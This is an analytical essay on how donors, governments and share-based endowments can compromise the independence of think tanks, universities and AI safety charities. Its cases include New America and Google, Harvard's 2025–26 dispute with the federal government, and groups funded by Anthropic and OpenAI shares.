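A donor can have more influence than its share of an institute's total budget suggests, because donors often fund a particular program. That program's staff may depend on two or three donors even when the institute has dozens. Carnegie received $54.6 million in contributions in 2024, and 94 percent of it came with restrictions.

Donors to Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program in 2024 included Japan's foreign ministry, two parts of the US government that deal with nuclear weapons, and the Ploughshares Fund, which supports work to reduce them. This mix gives the program some protection, since a report that offends one donor may please another. Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program, which works on AI, received between $100,000 and $249,999 from OpenAI. Google gave a combined $550,000 to $999,999 to that program and Carnegie's corporate membership scheme.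 An AI safety group could likewise have an endowment of nearly half a billion dollars and still accept AI companies' money for its work on AI.

Several of Carnegie's trustees are also large donors. Vice chair Steven Denning and his wife provided the money to start its climate program in 2022 and gave at least $2 million in 2024. Climate policy is a sensible subject for a foreign-policy institute, but an outsider can't tell whether Carnegie would have given it the same priority without the offer of money.

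Endowed chairs protect individual researchers better because the holder doesn't need to find a donor for their salary, although they may still need one for research assistants and travel. Of the $106 million that Brookings must keep permanently, $83.3 million is for chairs and fellowships.

### Brookings and Qatar

In September 2014, Eric Lipton, Brooke Williams and Nicholas Confessore reported in the New York Times article *Foreign Powers Buy Influence at Think Tanks* that at least 64 foreign governments, state-controlled bodies or officials had given at least $92 million to 28 American research groups since 2011. In 2013 Qatar had agreed to give Brookings $14.8 million over four years, partly for a Brookings center in Doha.

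Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow at the center, told the newspaper that he had learned at his job interview that he couldn't criticize the Qatari government in his papers. Brookings replied that strict internal policies kept funders from influencing its scholars. It pointed to reports from the Doha center that questioned Qatar's education reforms and criticized the country's support for militants in Syria.

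The published reports are good evidence against a complete ban on criticism, but they can't show whether scholars dropped other criticisms. Ali's account is one person's description of a conversation. His account and Brookings' could both be true if different managers gave different instructions, or if the center tolerated criticism only on some subjects.

Qatar's gift averaged $3.7 million a year, which would be 3.5 percent of Brookings' total spending in 2025 but 24 percent of its spending on foreign policy studies. The board could have replaced Qatar's money from the endowment, at least for a few years. Brookings took the money because it wanted to do more work than the endowment could pay for.

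Disclosing donors had not settled the matter either. The Brookings Institution has published lists of its donors since 1983, so readers could learn that Qatar gave money, but not what anyone had said in a job interview.

A year later, Robert Litan, an unpaid Brookings affiliate, resigned at the request of its president after Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Brookings to object to his congressional testimony. Litan had told Congress that a proposed rule for financial advisers would hurt small savers. Capital Group, an investment company with an interest in the rule, had paid for his study, which he disclosed in his testimony. Brookings said he had broken its policy against using its name when testifying. His defenders thought it had punished him for a conclusion that a powerful senator disliked. The policy did exist and Litan admitted overlooking it, so the case doesn't prove that Brookings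 gave in to Warren. But she wasn't a donor, so a larger endowment would not have reduced the embarrassment her letter caused.

### New America and Google

New America, a Washington think tank that relied on donors, had received more than $21 million since 1999 from Google, the company's chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. Schmidt also chaired New America's board until 2016. Barry Lynn led the think tank's Open Markets team, which argued that large technology companies had too much power.

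In June 2017 the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn praised the decision on New America's website and urged American regulators to follow it. Kenneth Vogel's New York Times article *Google Critic Ousted From Think Tank Funded by the Tech Giant* (2017) reports that Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, he was unhappy with the statement. The statement disappeared from the site and returned a few hours later. Two days after it first appeared, Slaughter told Lynn that his team had to leave. About ten people went with him and founded the Open Markets Institute.

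Slaughter denied that Google had influenced the decision. She said Lynn had repeatedly failed to meet New America's standards of openness and collegiality, and she told him by email that the split was "in no way based on the content" of his work. Google denied threatening to withdraw its funding and said it respected the independence of the groups it supported. Lynn believed he had lost his job for criticizing a donor.

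An email from the year before the split is more revealing than either side's account of it. When Lynn was organizing a conference about monopolies in 2016, Slaughter reminded him that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and asked him to think about how he was "imperiling funding for others". The conference went ahead, but the email shows a manager weighing a researcher's plans against a donor's likely reaction without Google having to demand it.

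The gifts averaged about $1.2 million a year, a few percent of New America's budget. An endowment of about $29 million with a 4 percent annual payout could have replaced them. It might not have prevented the email, though, because Slaughter was worried about losing an increase in the gifts.

### Trustees and donors at the Heritage Foundation

The conservative Heritage Foundation raises most of its budget from donors but has large reserves. In October 2025 its president, Kevin Roberts, published a video defending the broadcaster Tucker Carlson after Carlson's friendly interview with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Roberts said he abhorred Fuentes's views but refused to "cancel" Carlson, and he called Carlson's critics a "venomous coalition".

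Staff, donors and trustees objected. Roberts apologized for some of his wording but did not withdraw the whole video, so the legal scholar Robert George left the board in November. Two more trustees resigned in December, including Abby Spencer Moffat, who runs a foundation that has donated to Heritage. That month more than a dozen employees moved to a group founded by former vice president Mike Pence. Roberts remained president with the support of most of the board.

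The trustees who resigned thought Heritage had damaged its moral standing, while Roberts's supporters saw an attempt to dictate whom conservatives may associate with. Although the dispute wasn't about a research finding, it is useful evidence because donors used the same power as in New America's case, and people who dislike donor pressure there may welcome it at Heritage.

Heritage's reserves and its many small donors made it easier for the board to resist large donors, but reserves can't stop trustees from resigning publicly or researchers from leaving for a rival with money to hire them.

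### Self-censorship among nuclear analysts

Donor pressure normally stays private, and cases like New America's become public because someone speaks out. To look for such pressure, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, researchers at Sciences Po in Paris, interviewed people who work on nuclear weapons policy, including analysts and grant managers, for *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022). They also examined the finances of leading foreign-policy think tanks, many of which take money from nuclear-armed governments or from companies that help build nuclear weapons.

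Researchers found that funding affects analysis in three ways. Funders or managers occasionally censor a text. More often, analysts censor themselves by avoiding a subject or toning down a conclusion that might upset a donor. The third way, which the researchers call perspective filtering, is that institutes tend to hire and promote people whose views donors are happy to support. As a result, the field as a whole can favor its funders' views even when each analyst writes exactly what they believe.

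Filtering is the hardest of these to fix with an endowment. If a board endows an institute after twenty years of hiring people its donors liked, those people will keep their views and probably hire colleagues who share them. Most of the bias would therefore last for years after the endowment had removed the reason for it.

The study is strong evidence that self-censorship happens, because people have little reason to invent an unflattering story about themselves. It can't show how common self-censorship is. Analysts with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, while those who have adapted fully to their donors may not notice anything to report. Egeland and Pelopidas also have a stake in the answer, since their own research program refuses money from the nuclear weapons sector and from anti-nuclear activists. Their work supports the claim that funders have influence, but they did not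 compare endowed institutes with others, so it doesn't show that permanent capital reduces that influence.

### What donor lists reveal

In January 2025 the Quincy Institute launched a public database of money that foreign governments, the US government and military contractors give to the 50 leading American foreign-policy think tanks. *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), by Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout, rates nine of the 50 as fully transparent about their donors, 23 as partly transparent and 18 as entirely opaque.

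Over five years, foreign governments gave the 50 think tanks at least $110 million, and military contractors gave them at least $34.7 million. Brookings has a large endowment but still accepted about $17 million from foreign governments, second only to the Atlantic Council.

These totals are minimums, because they omit any money the opaque institutes received and many of the others disclose gifts only in ranges. Carnegie's top range is "$2,000,000 and above", so readers can't tell whether Japan's foreign ministry gave Carnegie's nuclear program $2 million or $10 million. Donor lists also leave out the terms of each gift, which matter more than the exact amount.

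The Quincy Institute often accuses its rivals of serving military contractors, so it isn't a neutral judge. But its scores rest mostly on whether an institute publishes certain facts, which anyone can check. The scores measure openness rather than freedom from donor pressure, and an institute can quickly raise its score by publishing those facts, without turning down any donations.

### Looking for a fair comparison

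Even with a good measure of independence, a simple comparison of endowed and donor-funded institutes would mislead about the effect of endowments. Endowed institutes tend to be older and richer, so they can hire famous scholars who would be hard to intimidate anywhere. Donors also choose which institutes to endow. If they choose ones already known for independence, endowments will seem to have more effect than they do. Donors may also choose institutes whose views they like, and those institutes may never need to publish anything that offends them.

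Successful donor pressure is also hard to count. An analyst who abandons an idea before writing it down leaves no draft to find, whereas newspapers may report on an institute that resists. The most independent institutes could therefore appear to have the most trouble with their donors.

The closest thing to a fair test would follow the same institutes over time. Researchers could collect what each institute published about a government before and after that government started paying it, and ask readers who don't know the dates to rate how critical each paper is. Suppose institutes without endowments went from ten critical papers a year to six, while institutes that cover a third of their budgets from endowments went from ten to nine. The difference of three papers a year would be an estimate of how much the endowments helped. Comparing each institute with its own past would make its age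 and fame matter much less.

Governments may choose to fund institutes that are already becoming friendlier to them, which would make the money's effect look larger than it is. The researchers could reduce this problem by studying cases where funding stopped for unrelated reasons, such as a government cutting all its grants abroad after an election. If criticism of that government then rose most at the institutes without endowments, that would be good evidence that the grants had been limiting criticism and that endowments had offered some protection. The test needs exact dates and amounts for each gift, which most think tanks don't publish.

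## Whether endowments protected US universities from federal pressure

In spring 2025 the Trump administration began freezing and cancelling research grants at some of the richest US universities and demanded changes in how they were run. The universities differed widely in wealth but faced similar threats, so their responses offer a rough test of whether an endowment makes an institution independent of the government.

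### What the government could threaten

The government could apply pressure most quickly through research grants. Universities usually pay for federally funded research first and claim the money back, so an agency can cause a shortfall within weeks by not reimbursing them. The government terminated more than 900 multiyear grants to Harvard in spring 2025, according to the university's *Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025*.

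The administration also tried to stop Harvard from hosting foreign students, who make up more than a quarter of its enrolment. Courts blocked the ban, and an appeals court was still considering what to do with one of the blocking orders more than ten months after the president's proclamation had expired, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Questions Need To Rule On Expired Harvard Visa Ban*. Higher Ed Dive (2025) reported that the government had threatened Harvard's access to federal student aid in a dispute over admissions data. The government had also asked for $500 million to settle its investigations, a request that Harvard's president, Alan Garber, dismissed. The administration also threatened to revoke Harvard's tax exemption. In July 2025, Congress raised the tax on rich universities' investment income.

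A university with savings can keep a laboratory open after its grant stops, but it can't buy visas for its students.

### How far Harvard's endowment could stretch

Harvard's endowment was worth $56.9 billion in June 2025. In fiscal 2024, the last full year before the cuts, Harvard received $686.5 million in federal research funding. The table compares that annual funding with the money Harvard had, ignoring investment returns.

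| Money available in 2025 | Amount | Years of federal research income |
|---|---|---|
| Whole endowment | $56.9 billion | 83 |
| Endowment without donor restrictions | $10.2 billion | 15 |
| Endowment the university could use for any program | Under $2.9 billion | About 4 at most |
| Cash and short-term investments outside the endowment | $2.4 billion | 3.5 |
| Central contingency fund set up after the cuts | $250 million | 0.4 |

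Harvard's endowment consists of about 14,765 separate funds, and donors have restricted more than 80 percent of its value. Professorships account for 22 percent and student support for 19 percent, but research for only 6 percent. The university's governing board could vote to spend the $10.2 billion without donor restrictions, known as a quasi-endowment, though most of it is assigned to a particular school or unit.

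Harvard was also already using that $10.2 billion, which paid out $476 million for operations in fiscal 2025. If Harvard had kept up those payments and replaced all its federal research income too, it would have needed about $1.16 billion a year, and the money would have lasted about 11 years at a return of 4 percent after fees and inflation. The whole endowment paid out $2.5 billion, or 37 percent of Harvard's operating revenue, so money moved to laboratories would usually have come from professors' salaries or scholarships.

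Part of the endowment is also hard to sell. Private equity, mostly stakes in funds that own unlisted companies, grew from 16 to 41 percent of the portfolio in eight years, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Harvard’s Calculated Risk Leads to 11.9% Reward in Fiscal 2025*. Harvard expected its private equity funds to last another four to ten years. It had also promised to pay $11.7 billion more into outside funds when their managers asked, which exceeds its entire quasi-endowment.

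Harvard therefore issued $1.2 billion of bonds in fiscal 2025, partly to have more cash available. MassDevelopment's *Revenue Bonds, Harvard University Issue, Series 2026A* (2026) raised another $696 million, although Harvard's total debt barely changed that year. The endowment helped without being spent, because it supports the top credit rating that lets Harvard borrow cheaply.

Despite these limits, Harvard had options. A restricted scholarship fund can free general money that would otherwise have paid for scholarships, and the board could lawfully have spent billions of dollars. Harvard mostly cut costs instead. Salaries and wages fell by $104 million in fiscal 2026, even though the endowment returned 27 percent and grew to nearly $68 billion, as Blonigen and Lee reported in *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return* (2026). The university had an overall surplus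 of $100 million but a deficit of $78.7 million in unrestricted funds.

Harvard itself paid for roughly $400 million of the $1.2 billion it spent on research in fiscal 2026, when its federally sponsored research fell by about a third on a comparable basis, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Much of that $400 million wasn't a response to the cuts, because in fiscal 2024 research had already cost Harvard about $320 million more than its sponsors paid.

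The strain was clearest in the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Harvard's largest school, whose share of the endowment was $23 billion in 2025. Its unrestricted reserves fell from $207 million in fiscal 2023 to $112 million in fiscal 2026, below its target of $175 million (Gerstein and Mahajan, *FAS Unrestricted Reserves Decline Amid Record Fundraising Year*, 2026). The school eliminated 165 positions in the summer of 2026.

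### Refusals and settlements

Harvard rejected the federal government's demands in April 2025 and sued after it froze $2.2 billion in grants. That September, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were illegal retaliation. Her decision restored more than $2.6 billion, and Harvard is receiving the money again, according to KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026).

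The government appealed, and at a hearing on October 5, 2026, it argued mainly that the dispute was about contracts, so only the Court of Federal Claims could order it to pay. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) described the three judges as skeptical. Harvard's lawyer replied that the case concerned free speech and civil-rights law and so didn't belong in a claims court, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). The judges didn't rule that day.

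Harvard's initial court win didn't restore its federal research funding to its earlier level. *Harvard logs $100M surplus despite 20% drop in federal research money* (Higher Ed Dive, 2026) reports that the university's finance leaders blamed fewer new awards and slower spending on existing ones. A court can order the government to pay a grant it cancelled unlawfully, but a university will find it much harder to prove that an agency rejected a new application as punishment. This is another case of renewal pressure, with the government as the funder. Even after the government reinstated grants in 2025, Harvard advised its researchers to be careful about new multiyear commitments (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

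The table compares Harvard with six other universities. The endowments are from 2024, before the disputes began, and the figures per student are approximate.

| University | Endowment | Per student | Response | Terms or later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | $53.2 billion | $2.2 million | Refused and sued | Won in September 2025; appeal heard in October 2026 |
| MIT | $24.6 billion | $2.1 million | Refused the "compact" in October 2025 | No payment |
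| Brown | $7.2 billion | $650,000 | Settled in July 2025 | $50 million for job training over ten years |
| Northwestern | $14.3 billion | $600,000 | Settled in November 2025 | $75 million to the government |
| Columbia | $14.8 billion | $400,000 | Settled in July 2025 | $221 million and an outside monitor |
| Cornell | $10.7 billion | $400,000 | Settled in November 2025 | $30 million to the government and $30 million for farm research |
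| George Mason | Under $0.4 billion | Under $10,000 | Refused a demand in August 2025 | New board members in January 2026 |

Columbia lost about $400 million in grants in March 2025 and soon accepted many of the government's demands. Its settlement restored most of the grants, and Columbia did not admit wrongdoing. The university had been receiving about $1.3 billion a year from the federal government, roughly a fifth of its revenue, and its endowment equalled only 11 years of that funding.

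After the government froze about $790 million in April 2025, Northwestern used its own money to keep research going, reportedly spending $30 million to $40 million a month. Over a year, that would have been about 3 percent of its endowment on top of the usual payout. It settled after seven months. The agreements with Columbia, Brown, Cornell and Northwestern were all written to run into 2028, so none had reached its halfway point by November 2026.

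In October 2025 the administration offered MIT and eight other universities preference in federal funding if they signed a compact with conditions on tuition, admissions, foreign students and the treatment of conservative ideas. MIT was the first to refuse. Its president, Sally Kornbluth, wrote that research funding should depend on "scientific merit alone". Turning down an offer is easier than holding out while grants are frozen. Brown also refused the compact, less than three months after settling with the administration. The University of Arizona, a public university with an endowment of less than $30,000 per student, refused it too.

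George Mason, a public university in Virginia, had an even smaller endowment. The federal Education Department said the university had illegally considered race in hiring and promotion, and demanded a personal apology from the university's president, Gregory Washington. He refused.

### Whether wealth explains who resisted

Harvard and MIT have larger endowments per student than the four universities that settled, but George Mason and Arizona have small ones and didn't give in either. A handful of cases can't establish a pattern, particularly when the government chose whom to target and what to ask for.

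A university's dependence on federal money probably mattered more than its wealth alone. Columbia's medical school brings in a large share of the university's federal grants. Harvard's teaching hospitals are separate institutions that apply for their own grants, which is one reason federal research money made up only 11 percent of Harvard's revenue in fiscal 2024.

The government's demands to Harvard also included outside audits of the political views of its students and staff, which few universities could accept and still call themselves independent. Because the government put its demands in writing, retaliation was easier to prove. Legal protection also costs far less than an endowment. In 2025, researchers and faculty groups at the University of California won court orders that restored grants and barred the government from fining the university, even though the university itself hadn't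 sued.

Leadership and local politics may explain other cases. Columbia had changed presidents twice in the year before it settled, and Northwestern's president had announced his resignation. At George Mason, Democratic state senators had blocked the Republican governor's board nominees, so the board had too few members to act against the university's president, Gregory Washington. A new Democratic governor appointed more members in January 2026.

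Harvard's wealth still helped it hold out for the nearly five months between the freeze and the ruling. Five months of federal research income comes to about $286 million. Harvard's legal costs were perhaps as much as $157 million in fiscal 2026, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026). Together these sums are less than 1 percent of the endowment. A far smaller fund could have let Harvard outlast the court case, as long as the money was easy to spend.

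### The tax on endowment income

In 2017 Congress imposed a 1.4 percent tax on the net investment income of private universities with at least 500 students and $500,000 of endowment per student. The law of July 2025 replaced the single rate with three:

| Endowment per student | Tax rate |
|---|---|
| Under $500,000 | None |
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% |
| Over $750,000, up to $2 million | 4% |
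| Over $2 million | 8% |

The House of Representatives passed the proposed 21 percent top rate, but the Senate lowered it. The final law also exempts universities with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students, so several small, very rich colleges now pay no endowment tax.

A university pays its rate on all its net investment income, so crossing a threshold can sharply increase its tax. A university with 4,000 students, an $8 billion endowment and $400 million of net investment income has exactly $2 million of endowment per student and owes 4 percent, or $16 million. If one student leaves, it moves into the top bracket and owes 8 percent, or $32 million.

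The new rates apply to tax years that begin after 2025. For universities whose tax year starts in July, the first such year is 2026–27, and they normally have to file and pay by November 2027. Harvard expects to owe about $300 million a year, more than twice the $123 million fall in its federal research revenue in fiscal 2026. It has already recorded a liability of $1.9 billion, mostly for future taxes on unrealized gains.

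Blonigen and Lee reported that Harvard also owed nearly $181 million on the endowment's income for fiscal 2026 at the old rate. That implies about $13 billion of taxable income, whereas a $300 million annual bill under the new tax would imply less than $4 billion a year. Harvard may have sold assets early to avoid the higher rate.

The tax gives the government less control over a university than a grant freeze does, because a university can't lower its rate by closing a department or dismissing a critic. But Harvard can't undo the tax by proving that its grants were frozen in retaliation, and Congress could raise the rate again. The compact also singled out wealthy universities. It would have required those with endowments of more than $2 million per undergraduate to teach the hard sciences tuition-free.

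### Universities that protect the fund

If endowments worked as insurance, universities would spend more from them when other income fell and would avoid deep cuts after a market crash. Jeffrey Brown, Stephen Dimmock and colleagues (2014) tested this in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, using data on American doctoral universities. After their endowments lost money, universities paid out less than their own spending rules called for, but they didn't make a matching increase after gains.

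Smoothing can't explain this, because a smoothing rule treats gains and losses alike. The researchers called it "endowment hoarding". The hoarding was strongest when the endowment was close to its value at the start of the current president's term, which suggests that presidents don't want to leave a smaller fund than they inherited. After large losses, universities cut tenure-track faculty and support staff, but the researchers found no similar cut in administrators.

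The study is about market losses, whereas Harvard lost outside income while its endowment was growing. It would have been easier for the endowment to make up for lost income in 2026 than after a crash. Yet Harvard's distribution fell from 4.7 percent of the endowment's opening value in fiscal 2025 to about 4.6 percent in fiscal 2026. Harvard has kept the distribution flat for fiscal 2027, which lowers it to about 3.8 percent, or 4.3 percent including the expected tax.

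Some of the fall is ordinary smoothing after an unusually good year. Harvard's chief financial officer, Ritu Kalra, argued reasonably for caution in Harvard Gazette's *‘Our focus has been on resiliency.’* (2026), saying that "markets can take back what they give". But a board that saves both when markets may fall and when they have fallen will rarely use its reserve. Other universities have made similar choices. Higher Ed Dive's *A look at the eye-popping endowment gains at Harvard, WashU, Stanford* (2026) reported that Washington University in St. Louis earned 37.3 percent in a year of layoffs, and that S&P Global Ratings found most institutions were preserving their resources.

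### Lessons for a small research charity

An AI safety group with no students and no federal grants avoids much of this pressure. The government has no grants to cancel, and the endowment tax covers only universities and colleges. The group's capital can also be much easier to use than a university's. A group with $250 million of unrestricted money in listed shares and bonds can sell them within days and spend the proceeds on any part of its mission.

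The threat to tax exemption does apply to the AI safety group. If the group lost its exemption and had to pay the 21 percent corporate tax on its whole 7 percent return, with no deductions, the return would fall to about 5.5 percent. With fees and inflation unchanged, the sustainable payout would drop from 4 percent to about 2.5 percent, and the yearly budget from $10 million to $6.3 million. New donors would also lose their tax deduction. The group could challenge the decision in court, but it would need money for lawyers while it waited for a ruling. Officials can also investigate a charity or refuse visas to researchers it wants to hire from abroad.

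Legal costs are harder for a small group to bear. Harvard's came to about 2 percent of its operating budget, but a case that cost $3 million a year would take 30 percent of a $10 million budget. A small group also has no large body of alumni to appeal to, while Harvard raised a record $684 million in gifts for current use during its dispute.

As with a clawback, a large unrestricted fund can raise the price of a settlement. A university can truthfully say that the law forbids it to spend a scholarship fund on a settlement, but a charity that is free to spend its whole fund can't make that argument.

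A small group could also repeat the universities' mistake of committing the whole payout to permanent staff. It would then have to choose between layoffs and spending capital, and Brown and colleagues' findings suggest that many boards would choose layoffs. The group could instead keep a year's budget and $3 million for legal costs in a separate reserve, with a written rule for when the board must use it. For the group with a $10 million budget, the reserve would be $13 million, about 5 percent of its $250 million.

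## Endowments made of AI-company shares

Harvard spreads its endowment over so many investments that no professor's research paper could noticeably reduce it. An AI safety group may not have this protection, because many of the people who could afford to endow one got rich from AI companies and would find it easiest to give shares in them. An irrevocable gift of shares makes the group independent of the donor, who can't take it back, but the group's budget then depends on the value of a company it may need to criticize.

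Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that corporations often pay directors in stock, which "helps to align their incentives with the financial interests of stockholders". A safety group endowed with Anthropic stock would have some of the same incentive.

### What a critical report could cost

Suppose a group has a $200 million fund, with $120 million of it in one developer's shares, and spends 5 percent of the fund, or $10 million, each year. The group publishes a report on dangerous flaws in the developer's newest model, and the share price falls by 10 percent. The fund loses $12 million, which is more than a year's budget, but annual spending falls only to $9.4 million, or 5 percent of the remaining $188 million.

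However, one report would rarely move the price that far. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, which valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A 10 percent fall from that price would mean investors valued the company at about $110 billion less.

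Financial news caused most of the changes in Anthropic's expected value that autumn. Prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, then at $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after it briefed them on its finances, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. After the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4 percent on November 5, they discussed $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. On its first day of trading, the stock opened at $111.50 and closed 13 percent lower at $97.17.

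Investors have also heard the general warnings. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The offering still sold above its planned price range. To move the price, a report would have to contain new information about the company's future income, such as evidence of a flaw that would force it to withdraw its main product. Reports have moved share prices in other industries. In 2023 the short seller Hindenburg Research accused India's Adani Group of fraud, and the group's listed companies lost more than $100 billion in value within weeks.

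If a typical safety report has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a 10 percent fall, the group's expected loss is $120,000, far below the $1.6 million that the grant-funded group in the earlier example could expect to lose by offending its main funder.

Campaigning for regulation creates a bigger conflict than publishing findings does. A law that stopped developers from training more powerful models might halve the share price, which would cost the group $60 million, or six years' budget. If the group's support made the law 1 percentage point more likely to pass, that support would cost the group an expected $600,000. The directors would also know that their endowment would be worth more if their campaign failed.

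### Who holds the shares

The table lists the main holdings that AI safety groups depend on or might benefit from. Anthropic shares are valued at the offer price of $83.

| Holder | Holding | Value | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI in October 2025, plus rights to more shares | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | The foundation |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | About 1.69 billion shares, 80% of them pledged | $112 billion for the pledged part | The founders |
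| Anthropic, to match staff gifts | More than 550 million shares | At least $46 billion | The company, until it transfers them |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Nearly 850 million shares | About $70 billion | The company |
| Jaan Tallinn | An estimated 1.15% of Anthropic | $15.6 billion | Tallinn, through his investment company |
| Nonprofit that received Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's stake | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

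The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, got its 26 percent stake when the company restructured. It also has a warrant for more shares if OpenAI reaches a valuation milestone, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At the end of 2025, the equity was worth about $140.2 billion and the share rights $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of equity and share rights. A 5 percent payout on the equity alone would be $7 billion a year, nearly four times what the main AI safety funders together expected to give in 2026.

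The foundation can't easily spend at that rate while OpenAI is unlisted, and a listing isn't expected before 2027. The foundation has promised at least $1 billion in grants over a year and $25 billion in the longer term, but gave no time frame for the larger sum, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Most of this money is for health and other causes. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the foundation's grantmaking on AI resilience, which includes model safety, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

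When OpenAI restructured, every director of the foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety and security committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said a second director would serve only the foundation within a year. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of nonprofits that has followed the restructuring, asked whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Sharing directors may also have a benefit, because the foundation, unlike an ordinary shareholder, can order the company to act on a safety finding.

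The Anthropic founders' pledge is large but not binding. The company describes it in the prospectus as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not set dates or named recipients, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, which relays Fortune's reporting. Even 1 percent of the pledge would be $1.1 billion, more than half the field's expected funding for 2026.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its program for matching gifts of shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving staff give and one for each share that newer staff give. TechCrunch estimated that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add $53 billion at a share price of about $95, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Its interviews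 suggested that much of this would go to AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. It has no minimum payout and does not have to publish its tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University pointed out in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that Anthropic therefore keeps control of the fund's decisions and can choose how much to disclose. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its shares for lobbying or political giving. A safety group that accepted the fund's grants would in effect be taking money from Anthropic.

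Coefficient Giving, the largest source of AI safety grants, mainly distributes the fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that in 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit, which they have not named, so that they would not profit personally. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much Coefficient Giving's funding depends on Anthropic's share price.

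### Jaan Tallinn's two roles

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and invested again in 2022. He put in a total of about $60 million through his company Metaplanet, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, which takes its figures from Forbes. At the offer price, the stake was worth about 260 times that amount, and it makes up roughly three-quarters of his estimated fortune. The 1.15 percent figure for the stake is an outside estimate. In Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), Tallinn said only that several later funding rounds had considerably diluted Metaplanet's holding.

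Tallinn is also one of the donors behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one of five directors of the Future of Life Institute, which refuses Anthropic's money. The institute says its board makes sure that its policy positions fit its mission. He therefore helps oversee a campaign that could cost him billions of dollars if it slowed AI development.

Tallinn's record suggests that he hasn't let this stop him. In 2023, when he already owned the shares, the institute published its open letter calling for a pause in the development of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. A skeptic could reply that Anthropic's main competitor made GPT-4, so a pause would have given Anthropic time to catch up. Tallinn has admitted the contradiction in funding a technology he fears. He has said he invests in AI companies so that he can be present and talk to the people there.

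### How the incentive differs

A safety group can depend on a developer's shares without owning any.

| Position | Example | What a critical report could do |
|---|---|---|
| The group holds shares | A university with a stake in OpenAI | Lower the value of its fund |
| A shareholder funds the group | A grantee of the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Leave the funder with less to give, or less willing to give it |
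| A director of the group holds shares | The Future of Life Institute | Cost the director money but leave the budget unchanged |
| A shareholder has promised the group shares | A charity that an Anthropic employee plans to support | Change the donor's mind |

The University of Michigan turned a $20 million investment in OpenAI into $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Its AI researchers probably don't think about the investment when they write papers, because the university's investment office is far removed from their laboratories and their salaries don't depend on one stock. In a thirty-person organization with a single endowment of AI-company shares, everyone would know how the share price was doing.

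A group that gets grants from a shareholder in an AI company relies on someone with a financial reason to dislike its findings to renew them. If the funder has $1 billion in a developer's shares, a 10 percent fall in the share price costs it $100 million. Moving the shares into a nonprofit, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, removes the donor's personal gain. But the nonprofit will still have less to give if the price falls, and its staff will still decide which grants to renew.

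When a director owns the shares instead of the endowment, only the director has a financial reason to soften a report. The director could delay publication or vote for a different research program. Colleagues can manage this conflict more easily than one created by the endowment's own shares, because they can exclude one director from a decision.

A promise of shares creates the strongest incentive to be cautious, because a report that doesn't affect the share price can still change the donor's mind. Suppose a group already owns $20 million of shares, and a report has a 1 in 100 chance of lowering the price by 10 percent. The expected loss is $20,000. If an employee of the company has instead made a revocable promise to give the same shares in 2028, and the report makes the donor 20 percentage points more likely to withdraw it, the expected loss is $4 million, or 200 times as much. These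 probabilities are invented, and some Anthropic employees might be more eager to support a group that had found a flaw in their company's model. But the group has to guess how its donor will react, and it will probably be cautious until it receives the shares.

Pledged money can take a long time to reach charities. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge promise to give away at least half their wealth. The Institute for Policy Studies found that the combined wealth of the original American signatories grew 283 percent in fifteen years. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) reports that much of their giving went to private foundations rather than directly to working charities.

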